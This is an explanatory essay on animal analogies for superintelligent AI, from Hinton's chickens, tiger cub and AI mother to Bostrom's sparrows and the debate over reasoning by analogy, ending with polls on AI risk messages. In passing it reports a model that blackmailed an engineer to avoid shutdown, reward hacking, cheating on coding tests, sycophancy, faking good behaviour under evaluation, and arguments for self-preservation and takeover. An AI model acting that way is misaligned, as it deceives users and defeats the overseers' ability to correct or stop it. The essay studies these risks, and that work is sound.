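A farmer keeps livestock for what they produce, and their comfort matters to him only as far as it affects the product. In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests that readers can get an idea of how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people by looking at how humans treat less intelligent animals. He grants that the analogy isn't perfect, but considers it the best example we can observe.

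Harari's example is cyborgs. Upgraded humans might still want meat, servants and status, so how humans have behaved is reasonable evidence about how they would behave. It is weaker evidence about a machine, which does not eat. Harari's example also makes Musk's neural lace seem less reassuring as a way out for humanity as a whole, since it could produce the cyborg elite Harari described.

Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known version of the farming image in a New Zealand interview, RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025). At the end, he said that anyone who wonders what life is like for a creature that isn't the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". He was using the chicken to show what it is like to live at the mercy of something cleverer, but he didn't describe its life in detail.

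In the same interview, Hinton said that it would be bad for people when they were no longer the most intelligent beings, "because we'd no longer be needed". Horses after the arrival of the tractor fit that fear better than chickens do. The problem for chickens is that people want them for food, and if people stopped eating them, no more chickens would go into sheds.

In September 2026, Hinton again compared humans with chickens, this time in intelligence. He discussed with CNN a machine as far above humans as humans are above chickens, according to a Hebrew report by the Israeli news site Srugim. He said the question would be how to make sure from the start that the machine didn't want to get rid of us, rather than how to stop it if it did.

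That seems right about the gap, since no plan a flock could carry out would defeat a determined farmer. But the farmer doesn't want to be rid of his chickens. He keeps them in a shed because he wants more of them. An AI that didn't want to be rid of people could still give them dreadful lives, so its developers would have to aim for more than that. Hinton seems to want more too, since Srugim also reports that he has found some hope in the idea of building AI that cares about people and has a basic desire to protect them.

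### What a superintelligence could want from people

Farming animals makes sense only while they are worth more to the farmer than they cost. A machine would have no use for human meat or milk, so if it farmed humans, it would most likely be for their work.

Discussing Musk's interview on StarTalk, the science presenter Bill Nye said that somebody is always, in a sense, shovelling the coal for computers, even though they seem to run by themselves. Even a computer with its own nuclear power station would need people to run the station. Nye thought this made the danger manageable. Hinton accepted the same fact in 2023 but was more pessimistic. TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions* quotes him as saying that AI might keep us around for a while to run the power stations, "But after that, maybe not."

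The warnings differ over how long AI would need people. In *AI 2027* the need lasts perhaps a year and a half. In 2028 people who have lost their jobs pour into special economic zones to build factories for very high pay, while the AI tells each of them what to do through a phone or a pair of glasses. By the end of that year the zones are producing a million robots a month. By late 2029 only a few niche industries, such as collecting old equipment for scrap, still have anything to sell to the robot economy. *AI 2027* calls its estimate of the speed very uncertain, but the sequence could be the same even if it took fifty years.

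An invented example shows how such a need could end. Suppose it costs $20,000 a year to feed, house and look after a person who repairs power lines, and $160,000 a year to run a robot that does the same job. An AI that cared only about the power lines would use people. But if the cost of robots halves every year, a robot costs $80,000 after one year, $40,000 after two, and $20,000 after three, the same as the person. After that, robots are cheaper, and the AI would waste money by using people.

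Economists often reply to such worries that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But those gains don't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. If a robot costs $10,000 a year, an AI might still hire a person for $9,000, which wouldn't be enough to buy food. Similarly, horses stopped pulling carts when their work became worth less than the hay they ate.

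A superintelligence might also want people for research, for company, or to sign documents that still legally require a human signature. It could meet any of these needs with far fewer than eight billion people. As long as it needed large numbers of workers, they would be more like horses or oxen, which have to stay fit enough to work, than like chickens, which only have to gain weight.

The one kind of AI that might farm people indefinitely is one whose goal is about people, such as Musk's happiness maximiser. It would never replace its humans with robots, because happy humans are what it produces. It would want as many of them as possible, each kept happy with as few resources as possible, and would let them go for a walk only if walking raised their dopamine more efficiently than an injection. An AI that wanted as many human approvals as it could get might run a similar farm, at least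 until it thought of changing humans into something else, as people bred wolves into corgis.

The farming of humans seems most likely to last if developers only partly succeed in giving an AI human values. A system with no interest in humans would have no reason to keep them once robots could do their work, and one that fully shared human values would not farm them. A system that had learned to value some measurable part of human life might farm them and consider the result a success.

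### A species can flourish while its members suffer

By numbers alone, the chicken is one of the most successful birds ever. It descends from a jungle bird of southern Asia, and there are now more chickens than people. People also slaughter tens of billions of them every year. Both facts are possible because a typical meat chicken lives for only about six weeks. It lives in a shed with thousands of others, and breeders have made it grow so quickly that it often struggles to support its own weight.

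Suppose a shed holds 20,000 chickens, and the farmer raises a new flock every seven weeks, including a week to clean the shed between flocks. He would raise about seven and a half flocks a year, or nearly 150,000 chickens. The number of birds in the shed at any one time would be steady from year to year, but it wouldn't show how long any of them lived.

Animals of a rare species can also live well. Only about a thousand mountain gorillas are left, but one in a well-guarded forest may live for decades among its relatives. Most people would surely choose the gorilla's life over the chicken's, although chickens are in no danger of extinction. When Butler claimed in 1863 that humans eating meat had made the lower animals happier on the whole, he was farming sheep on open hills, and broiler sheds did not yet exist.

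Forecasts about AI often cover only whether humanity will survive. Srugim reports that Hinton called a chance of about 10% that AI eventually causes human extinction "not unreasonable", while warning that such numbers are largely intuition. That 10% would not include a future in which an AI kept ten billion people in the human equivalent of livestock sheds.

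## AI as the animal to be raised or tamed, 2014–2026

People who compare humans with chickens fear that a superintelligence would decide how we live, as a farmer does for his chickens. In a *reversed comparison*, humans are in the farmer's place. The AI is the animal, usually a young one, and people have to raise or tame it while they are still stronger. I. J. Good may have had something like this in mind when he hoped for a "docile" machine. Speakers use reversed comparisons to talk about the years before superintelligence, when people can still affect how it turns out.

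### The sparrows and the owl

The best-known example is *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, which opens Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them. The owl could also look after their old and young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. An elder called Pastus suggests sending scouts to find an owlet or an egg. Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. Pastus replies that this sounds exceedingly difficult, and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start there.

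At the end of the fable, the flock flies off to look for an egg. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, afraid that the others will return with one before they have finished. According to SuperSummary's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle.

Bostrom does acknowledge Pastus's point, though, since the sparrows who stay behind soon find taming as hard as he said, especially without an owl to practise on. Gleiser (2014), a physicist who retold the fable in a column that October, asked how the sparrows could learn to domesticate an owl without having one. They could learn some of it. Alan Turing worked out a good deal about general-purpose computers before anyone had built one, and the sparrows could at least have found out that owls eat small birds, which might have been reason enough to abandon the plan.

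AI researchers can now practise controlling AI by testing and retraining the language models that companies have already built. Scronkfinkle's advice to learn to tame owls before bringing one home is therefore harder to follow to the letter, since some of what people know about controlling AI comes from having built it. But a method may work on today's models only because they are less capable than a superintelligence would be, just as a sparrow may manage to push an owlet back into the nest without having learned how to handle a grown owl.

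Like the ants and gorillas in other comparisons, the sparrows have no influence over what the stronger creature will want, because an owl's egg will produce an owl with an owl's appetite whatever they do.

### Working animals and cubs

Kate Darling, who studies robot ethics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares robots with animals to calm people's fears. In her book *The New Breed* (2021), she argues that robots are better compared with animals than with humans. Farmers used oxen for their strength, and armies used pigeons to carry messages, because these animals could do things that people couldn't. Robots could likewise add to human abilities instead of replacing people, and their owners could answer for any harm the robots did, as animal owners do.

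This comparison suits a warehouse robot well. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because farmers stayed in charge of their oxen partly by being much cleverer than the animals, and a superintelligence would be cleverer than people.

Other speakers chose animals that are easy to handle only when they are young. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, has compared AI to a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, a comparison that Matthew Barnett later criticized. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, from April 2025, Hinton says, "We are like somebody who has this really cute tiger cub." He adds that you should worry unless you can be very sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up.

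Hinton called the tiger cub comparison the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", so he was offering it as an illustration. He also put the chance of AI taking control at 10% to 20%, but Nolan reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that he called this figure a "wild guess".

Hinton's tiger cub helps people see that something can be harmless now and dangerous later. But we know from adult tigers that cubs become dangerous, and nobody has seen what AI will become. Someone who had never watched either animal grow up might not be able to tell a tiger cub from a large kitten. It would still be sensible to find out which it was before it grew, and Hinton needs only this weaker claim to justify much more safety research.

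In another respect, the tiger comparison makes the problem look too easy. An adult tiger is far stronger than its keeper, but zoos can hold it safely because it isn't intelligent enough to work out how to open its enclosure. Hinton is worried about AI that would be intelligent enough to escape human control.

In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Hinton about the tiger cub in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) and asked why people couldn't raise the most powerful cub to keep the others at bay. Hinton later said he would like international research institutes to work out how to train benevolent AIs. The most powerful of these could then control any malevolent AIs that bad actors trained, "because we won't be able to".

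### Creatures and ghosts

Mustafa Suleyman, while running Microsoft's AI division, called AI a new "digital species" in a TED talk. His image is friendlier than the cub, since he was describing companions that would help people through their lives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI to the frightening shapes he saw in his dark bedroom as a child. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech in Berkeley, California, Clark (2025) recalled that when he turned on the light, the shapes were only a pile of clothes on a chair or a lampshade. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "true creatures", a vaguer and more alarming term than "digital species". He wanted people to understand the creature, make peace with it and find a way to "tame it and live together".

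Clark used the word "creature" partly because he thinks developers grow AI systems more than they make them. Developers set up the right conditions, and something emerges that they couldn't have designed. Anthropic's latest model at the time also showed more signs of *situational awareness*, meaning it sometimes acted as though it knew what it was.

After the speech, someone asked Clark whether his view depended on AI systems being sentient. He said it didn't, because behaviour that people can't fully explain or predict is frightening either way. That is reasonable, but unpredictability alone doesn't justify the word "creature", since people can't fully predict storms either. Talk of taming makes sense only if AI systems also pursue goals that can conflict with ours, and Clark gives an example of this involving a boat in a video game.

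That same month, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, rejected the comparison with animals. In a blog post of 1 October 2025, quoted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*, he wrote that research on language models is "about summoning ghosts". By ghosts he meant imperfect copies of humanity that developers distil from its documents. In an interview quoted in Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he said that evolution shaped animals, whereas developers train language models to imitate people and what they have put on the internet.

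Karpathy and Clark agree that people are dealing with something strange. The ghost comparison is useful mainly because it discourages us from assuming that an AI wants what animals want, such as food or territory. It is less useful for working out what an AI does want, because there are no observations of ghosts to draw on. Karpathy was describing the models of 2025. He thought developers could make later models more like animals, and according to Willison, he also thought they should.

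### What an AI has in place of a tiger's instincts

A tiger stalks because its ancestors that stalked well left more cubs, and it keeps that instinct however kindly someone raises it. In 2003 a white tiger nearly killed the Las Vegas performer Roy Horn after years of appearing on stage with him.

A new neural network has no such history, so anything that works like an instinct must come from its training or its own reasoning. The largest influence is imitation. In his later post *The space of minds*, Karpathy says that most of a language model's training is simulating human text, with everything else added on top. Human writing is full of people who lie, plead and fight to stay alive. A model could therefore act out self-preservation because that is how such stories usually go, without anything like a tiger's drive to survive.

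Hinton gave blackmail as an example of what a model can pick up in this way. He told Thompson that the tiger cub "can already blackmail you", referring to a language model that had threatened an engineer who was going to turn it off. Anthropic had reported this behaviour from one of its own models, in a test with a fictional company and engineer. Hinton said nobody had trained the model to do this, and that it had learned this by absorbing text from the internet.

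Rewards also shape an AI's behaviour. Clark's boat came from an experiment that he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. Researchers had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled in the middle of the course, repeatedly hitting the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire. This odd behaviour came entirely from its trainers' poor choice of reward, since the agent had no ancestors to inherit it from.

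Hinton's main argument concerns reasoning. It is again instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any goal will adopt gaining power and staying switched on as subgoals. In Digital Watch's transcript, he starts to call staying switched on a self-preservation instinct, then corrects himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them."

That correction undermines his comparison of AI to a tiger cub. A tiger stalks even when it is well fed, whereas an AI that stayed switched on only as a means to its goal would have no reason to resist being switched off if that served the goal better. Developers could therefore make an AI safer by giving it different goals, which a keeper can't do for a tiger. But removing only its drive to survive wouldn't be enough, because the AI could work out from almost any remaining goal that it needed to survive.

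Karpathy gives some grounds for hope by pointing out that natural selection gave animals strong drives for power, status and dominance, and that language models haven't been through it. But Stephen Hawking's reply to a biologist who made a similar point in 2015 still applies: an extremely intelligent AI might gather resources even without those drives, to achieve its goal.

### Breeding foxes and training networks

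*Taming* changes how one animal behaves during its life, while *domestication* changes what a population inherits over many generations. Horn's tiger was tame in some sense but not domesticated.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment to domesticate silver foxes. His team in Siberia bred the foxes that were calmest around people, and deliberately didn't train them. After several decades, most of the foxes were eager for human company, and some had floppy ears or curly tails, which nobody had selected for. But the first foxes came from fur farms, so the experiment may not show how quickly people could domesticate a wild animal.

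Breeders estimate their progress with the formula *R* = *h*² × *S*. *S* is how far the chosen parents are above the average, *h*² is the share of the variation between animals that they reliably pass on, and *R* is the improvement in the next generation. If foxes average 4 out of 10 for tameness, the chosen parents average 7, and *h*² is 0.3, then *S* is 3, *R* is 0.9, and the cubs will average 4.9. The cubs don't inherit the rest of their parents' advantage, which came from things like a calm upbringing.

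Training a neural network is much more direct. The strengths of the network's connections are numbers called *weights*. For each weight, a program calculates whether a small increase would make the network's error larger or smaller, and then moves the weight in the better direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

If a weight is 0.80, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.80 − (2 × 0.01) = 0.78. The program makes this kind of adjustment to billions of weights at once, and repeats it many thousands of times. Belyaev had to wait for a tamer fox to be born, but developers can adjust the numbers that produce the behaviour they dislike. They can also save every version and return to an earlier one. So if people could domesticate foxes with a method as crude as breeding, it seems reasonable to hope that they can do at least as well with AI.

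The fox experiment is also a reason for caution, because breeders and AI developers both select for what they can observe. Some of the foxes developed floppy ears, which Belyaev's team hadn't selected for. The ears were harmless, but a side effect in an AI's goals might not be, and nobody could see it by looking.

Like a farmer's bulls, the foxes also couldn't pretend to be gentle to pass the test. Hinton calls an AI's ability to pretend in this way the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, according to *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026).

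Another difference is that the foxes didn't become much more capable as they became tamer. A fox from the fortieth generation could do about as much damage as one from the first, so the team could learn from its mistakes at little risk. AI companies try to make each generation of models much more capable than the last, so they have to judge from one model's behaviour whether a more capable one will be safe.

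Something like domestication is also happening in the market, but an AI bred to be liked would not necessarily be good for people, however tame it seemed. Karpathy says that "commercial evolution" shapes language models more than biological evolution does, because companies keep the versions that users like. He thinks this makes the models crave approval. In the newsletter that carries his own speech, Clark describes a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, but became less willing to repair their quarrels after reading them.

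### From tiger cub to mother

In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton compared AI to a mother and people to her baby, instead of casting people as the keepers. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he said people should stop trying to dominate AI and give it "maternal instincts" instead. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. Hinton called the mother and baby the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, since the baby largely controls what its mother does.

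Zhao (2025), who interviewed him that December, reports that he had held the idea for only a few months. He was still using both images in October 2026, at a science festival in Tenerife. Magdaleno reports that he said getting rid of the tiger cub wasn't an option because AI offers too many benefits. He argued that the intelligent thing to do was to move on to the image of the mother and baby.

He also answered the worry that a superintelligence might rewrite its own code and delete the instinct. A mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer without it. He argued that an AI that cared about people would likewise want to keep caring about them.

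The idea that an AI mother would want to keep her maternal instinct is probably the best part of Hinton's proposal. Unlike a tiger's keeper, who has to stay stronger than the tiger forever, a baby is safe with a good mother however much stronger she is. But an AI would have the same reason to keep any goal, including one that developers got slightly wrong. A reed warbler will work itself to exhaustion feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because its instinct responds to a gaping beak, whichever chick it belongs to. An AI might care just as devotedly about something that only resembles human welfare, and would resist any attempt to correct it. Hinton told the Las Vegas audience only that "most of" the AI mothers would want to keep the instinct.

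Nobody knows how to give an AI a maternal instinct. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton admitted he didn't know how to do it technically, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* points out that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first. Hinton told Zhao that evolution had put enormous effort into maternal instincts. Those instincts could evolve because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. An AI's success doesn't depend on human survival in a similar way unless developers make it do so. Even evolved maternal instincts are unreliable, since mothers in many species abandon or eat their young when conditions are bad.

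Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and an old friend of Hinton's, objected to his casting people as babies. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she said at the same conference, according to ABC 17 News. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby can get itself fed but has no say in where the family lives, and the people in Hinton's comparison would never grow up and take over their own lives as real babies do.

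TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that people need AI mothers and not AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Being unable to fire the AI is what worries anyone who shares Li's view. Hinton would presumably reply that people won't be able to fire a superintelligence anyway, so they should make sure it cares about them. If he is wrong and people can fire it, they have little reason to accept being its babies.

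They would also have little reason to accept it if they could get the benefits of AI without building a superintelligence. Hinton says people can't get rid of the tiger because of those benefits, and he gave CBS examples from health care, drug development and education. But someone who wants a pet can get a cat instead of a tiger. Similarly, AI tutors already exist, and a system that designs drugs need not be better than people at everything else.

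## The dispute over arguing from analogy, 2016–2026

Ajeya Cotra compared AI to a lion cub on a podcast, while discussing which mental pictures of AI are useful. The cub may be cute and charming, she said, but it is fundamentally alien to the people raising it, and as an adult it could tear off your face however well you brought it up. She said the same of baby chimpanzees. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI risk, asked why she hadn't compared AI to a golden retriever instead.

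### The lion cub and the golden retriever

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett 2024) collected ten comparisons from people discussing AI. In one, Rob Wiblin, the host of Cotra's podcast, said that predicting AI was a little bit like working out how octopuses will think when only their ancestor, the sea snail, exists. Barnett argued that listeners learn almost nothing from such analogies about how real AIs work, but come away with a detailed picture of them anyway. This can happen even when the speaker qualifies the comparison with "a little bit like".

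Barnett accepted the use of analogies to explain an idea or tell a story. He agreed that the cub shows that an AI *could* turn on the people who trained it, but objected to using it to show that this is likely, because the retriever would then be an equally fair choice. People breed dogs for friendliness, much as developers use training to select the behaviour they want, but nobody breeds chimpanzees this way. One commenter replied that the retriever was the more selective example, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species.

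Both sides can support their choice of animal with numbers. Suppose people have domesticated 10 of 100 species of large mammal, and are raising a million domesticated animals and 1,000 wild ones. A species picked at random has a 90% chance of being wild, but an animal picked at random from those people are raising has only a 0.1% chance. Neither figure is evidence about AI. A retriever puppy is safe largely because breeders reliably shaped its motives before its owner met it, and nobody has done that for the cub. Whether an AI's motives have been reliably shaped depends on how well training works.

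Barnett also complained that speakers choose analogies for the feeling they evoke. Given ten equally fair comparisons, some frightening and some reassuring, a speaker who picks at random will use a frightening one 30% of the time if three are frightening and 90% of the time if nine are. Hearing a frightening one is therefore some evidence that many of the ten are frightening. But if a campaigner always picks a frightening comparison, listeners learn only that at least one exists, and they learn just as little from a company that always picks a reassuring one, such as the puppy.

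Barnett wanted people to argue from detailed evidence about AI instead. If they did use past cases to estimate a probability, he wanted them to look for all the relevant ones, including those that didn't suit them. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* takes a similar position. It describes modern AI as fundamentally new and questions claims that AI will certainly cause something because it is "just like" something else, but recommends metaphors for teaching.

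### Whether anyone can do without analogies

Barnett also described the future he expected, in which AIs would be born into our society, shaped by us to fill human-shaped gaps in it, and would befriend hundreds of millions of people. A commenter pointed out that this made AIs sound like children, and so implied that a good upbringing would make them safe. Barnett answered that he had meant the description to be evocative and wasn't presenting an argument, and he added a note saying so. But the commenter had shown how easily an analogy can slip in unannounced. Listeners can at least question an open comparison, such as one to a lion cub.

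David Manheim, who also replied to Barnett, observed that the AIs in dispute don't exist yet, so everyone has to reason from something else. Barnett had called his expectations a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Manheim said this was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" without an explicit model of how AI will develop.

Today's language models are surely a better guide to future AI than lions are, since the same companies make both by similar methods. Another commenter thought this closeness was a danger, because people could easily assume that whatever keeps this year's models safe will also work on much more capable ones. Comparisons with aliens carry less of this risk, since few people would expect them to show exactly what an AI will do.

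Chris Leong suggested to Barnett that writers should offer analogies in pairs and say where between the two they think AI lies. He also defended the chimpanzee analogy as a useful answer to people who think that treating an AI kindly will make it moral. Cotra and Wiblin had discussed a rival picture, of AI as a tool like Google Maps, but Barnett thought the pairing was unfair because well-informed optimists didn't see AI that way. Leong's method works best when the other side chooses its own analogy, as the sceptic Maciej Cegłowski did in 2016 when he answered the usual comparisons with his emus and Hawking's cat.

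Another commenter thought it was a mistake to judge analogies by what they compare AI to. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and a student who objects that a field can't tie up a parcel has misunderstood the comparison. On this view, "AI is like a lion" is neither good nor bad until the speaker says what conclusion it is meant to support. Barnett broadly agreed, but said that in his experience people on these forums objected much more to comparisons with domestic animals than to those with aliens.

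### What a single case can disprove

One case is enough to disprove a general rule. Suppose someone says that AI will never turn on its makers, because no creature turns on those who raised it with kindness. A single chimpanzee that attacked a kind owner refutes the rule. The speaker could still be right about AI, but would need a different reason. Using an analogy this way is safe because it supports only a modest claim. A commenter noted that seven of the ten people Barnett quoted put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% or less, and took them to be arguing only that the danger was plausible.

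In a March 2023 article for *TIME* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave three comparisons that he considered valid for humanity facing a hostile superhuman AI: a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a very strong chess program; the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first; and *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. *Australopithecus*, a genus of small-brained, upright-walking human relatives in Africa, died out more than a million years before our species appeared. The two never fought, so readers have to imagine the result, which most will find easy.

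The three comparisons involve different advantages. People in the eleventh century had the same brains as ours and lacked only our knowledge and equipment, whereas *Australopithecus* couldn't have used our equipment even if we had handed it over. But in all three, the two sides are already opponents. The comparisons support the claim that people would lose a fight with a superintelligent AI, but someone could accept all three and still doubt that there would be a fight.

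Like Barnett, the keeper of an online "bank" of AI safety analogies accepts analogies as explanations, and wants anyone who uses one as evidence to cover all the similar cases. The keeper considers it riskier to use an analogy as a shortcut, without saying which similarity matters, because the listener can't check the reasoning. The keeper also prefers to save analogies for long conversations, where there is time to answer the obvious objections. Otherwise, a listener who spots a flaw in the comparison may dismiss the whole subject. Harket similarly complains that metaphors confuse newcomers when they become the main way of presenting the risk, even if the underlying arguments are sound.

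### The parables of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious, carefully tested messages and might oppose AI if somebody put the case bluntly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that one of the three parts is entirely a story about an AI named Sable. Barnett and his co-authors have a stake in the matter, because critics accuse their company, Mechanize, of doing work that will destroy the world.

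The book's main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people ended up wanting things like ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from how selection works. Training similarly adjusts an AI step by step to improve a score. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has more power, and that its preferences are very unlikely to match ours.

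Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, while training changes every connection in the network. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or about 6 billion bits of information. A brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, so describing them with even one bit each would take more than 16,000 times as much information. Evolution therefore can't set the connections one by one, and has to leave most of them to growth and learning. Barnett and colleagues think that training an AI is more like a person's learning during life. They say that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will reliably come to condemn it too.

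They are right that evolution is a poor model of training in this respect. But developers can control every connection and still not know which goal they have produced. An AI that values honesty and one that values approval could answer every training question identically, and so get the same score. The lending example is also less reassuring than it looks, because when medieval Europe condemned interest, its bankers learned to hide it in the exchange rates they charged.

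*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* tests another of the book's examples, the nearly calorie-free sweetener sucralose, which is meant to show how far people's tastes have drifted from what evolution "wanted". The reviewer points out that where food is plentiful, too much sugar harms health and fertility, so a substitute may bring people closer to what evolution "wanted". Eating sweetener does not keep people from having children. The reviewer complains that analogies "don't tell me where to stop", but still finds the book's basic logic sensible.

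I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* describes another of the book's analogies, an ice cube in hot water. You can predict that the ice will melt even though you can't predict the path of each molecule. This shows that people can sometimes forecast an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. But they are confident about ice because they have a well-tested theory of heat and have watched a lot of ice melt, and they have no comparable theory or experience of superintelligence.

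Some reviewers liked the book's parables better than its argument. Transformer's *Book Review* says the parables often convey the point well but are needlessly self-referential. It also says the book doesn't compellingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve our aims better. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of examples that "don't quite make sense" and premises the book doesn't fully explain. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by a reader who hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why it might be dangerous, calls the argument "completely abstract".

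Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering a theory that no observation could refute. The evidence in the book's online appendix includes models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered their users. Yudkowsky and Soares call these behaviors signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviors are distinctly human, and that models rarely behave this way.

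If the critics are right, though, the animal comparison becomes stronger evidence. The usual objection is that humans' treatment of animals shows only what humans are like. But an AI with human motives and much greater power would resemble us in our dealings with gorillas and chickens far more than an alien mind would, and we have treated both animals badly.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also shows how hard it is to follow Barnett's earlier advice. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that it makes little difference how slowly captive dragons grow up if they mean to roast you in the end. Barnett and colleagues fairly object that dragons don't exist, but in the same essay they compare a friendly AI to a coworker who brings in home-made cookies, and a partly controllable one to Microsoft. The Microsoft comparison shows that something can be too powerful to switch off easily and still be unable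 to take over the world, but not that AI would stay at that stage long enough for people to correct it.

Experiments can address some of these questions. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must want anything. When its writer reposted the review in 2026, he mentioned new results from Anthropic that might suggest AI models do want things. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when a positive grade would bring the punishment. They behaved as though they wanted to spare the author, which is some evidence of a fairly kind preference.

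### Lions in court and aliens in the laboratory

Analogies can also affect laws. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI policy, identified 55 ways of describing AI in a 2023 review, including as a brain, a tool and a weapon. He warned that careless analogies can lead to ineffective or even dangerous laws, especially once people stop questioning them. If a judge compared an AI to an animal, the choice of animal could matter. Under the traditional common law of England and America, the keeper of a lion had to pay for any injury it caused, however careful he had been, while a dog's owner usually had to pay only if he had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. Whether a developer had to pay for the first injury an AI caused could therefore depend on whether the judge compared the AI to a lion or a dog.

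Melanie Mitchell objects to describing AI as an "alien intelligence", and to everyday phrases such as "AI thinks". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report that she draws on the computer scientist Drew McDermott's warning about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to feel that it understands. Mitchell prefers to say that a system's output contains the answer, rather than that the system knows it. Her objection also applies to comparisons with tigers and cubs, since picturing an AI as a tiger means assuming that it has appetites.

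Other researchers have proposed comparing AI to things without minds instead. Freire and colleagues discuss comparing a language model to a library, which draws attention to the human writing the model depends on. But they also report the objection that models, unlike libraries, transform what they take in and produce new combinations. A library is an even worse comparison for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident is still alarming when described in Mitchell's plain style, as a list of what the programs did and which computers they took over.

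### Four questions to ask about an animal comparison

A reader who meets a new comparison can ask:

1. What is the claim, in a sentence that doesn't mention the animal? If there isn't one, the speaker has offered only a picture.
2. What caused the outcome in the animal's case, and what evidence is there, from AI itself, that the same cause would be present?
3. Which animal would an informed opponent choose, and what fact about AI would decide between the two?
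4. Does the example show that something can happen, or how likely it is? If the speaker gives a likelihood, how did he choose his cases?

Stephen Hawking's anthill analogy does well on the first question, because its claim about indifference makes sense without the ants. On the third, an opponent might instead choose a builder who goes around the nest of a protected bird. Only facts about AI can answer the second question or show which comparison fits better. On the last question, a single flooded anthill shows that harm can happen without malice, but not how likely it is.

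## What tests of AI risk messages have found, 2016–2026

Whether an animal comparison is fair is a separate question from whether it persuades people. A researcher could measure its effect by randomly assigning people to read one of two messages, identical except that only one mentions the animal, and comparing the two groups' answers. Studies of AI risk messages have mostly compared whole essays, arguments or themes instead, so they provide only indirect evidence about animal comparisons.

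### The second species argument in a poll

The most direct evidence comes from *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024), which describes four 2024 polls of Americans with about 570 participants in total, 500 of them in the main one. The polls used a list of arguments that Grace and Young had written for AI Impacts, including the second species argument, that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other species. Each participant first gave a *p(doom)*, their probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a p(doom) again.

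In the main poll, 20% of participants (about 100 people) raised their p(doom), 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If each of the 175 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so even the overall effect might be due to chance.

The second species argument did fairly well at raising p(doom), ranking in the group just below the top three, with two other arguments about AI systems that outdo people. The top three were about familiar human processes getting out of hand: people using AI to bring about futures that others would hate, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for anyone to steer.

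This ranking is weak evidence because the 500 people were split among eleven arguments, or about 45 readers per argument. At the average rates, nine of the 45 would raise their answer and seven would lower it. If two of the nine had kept their original answer, the argument would seem to have no effect.

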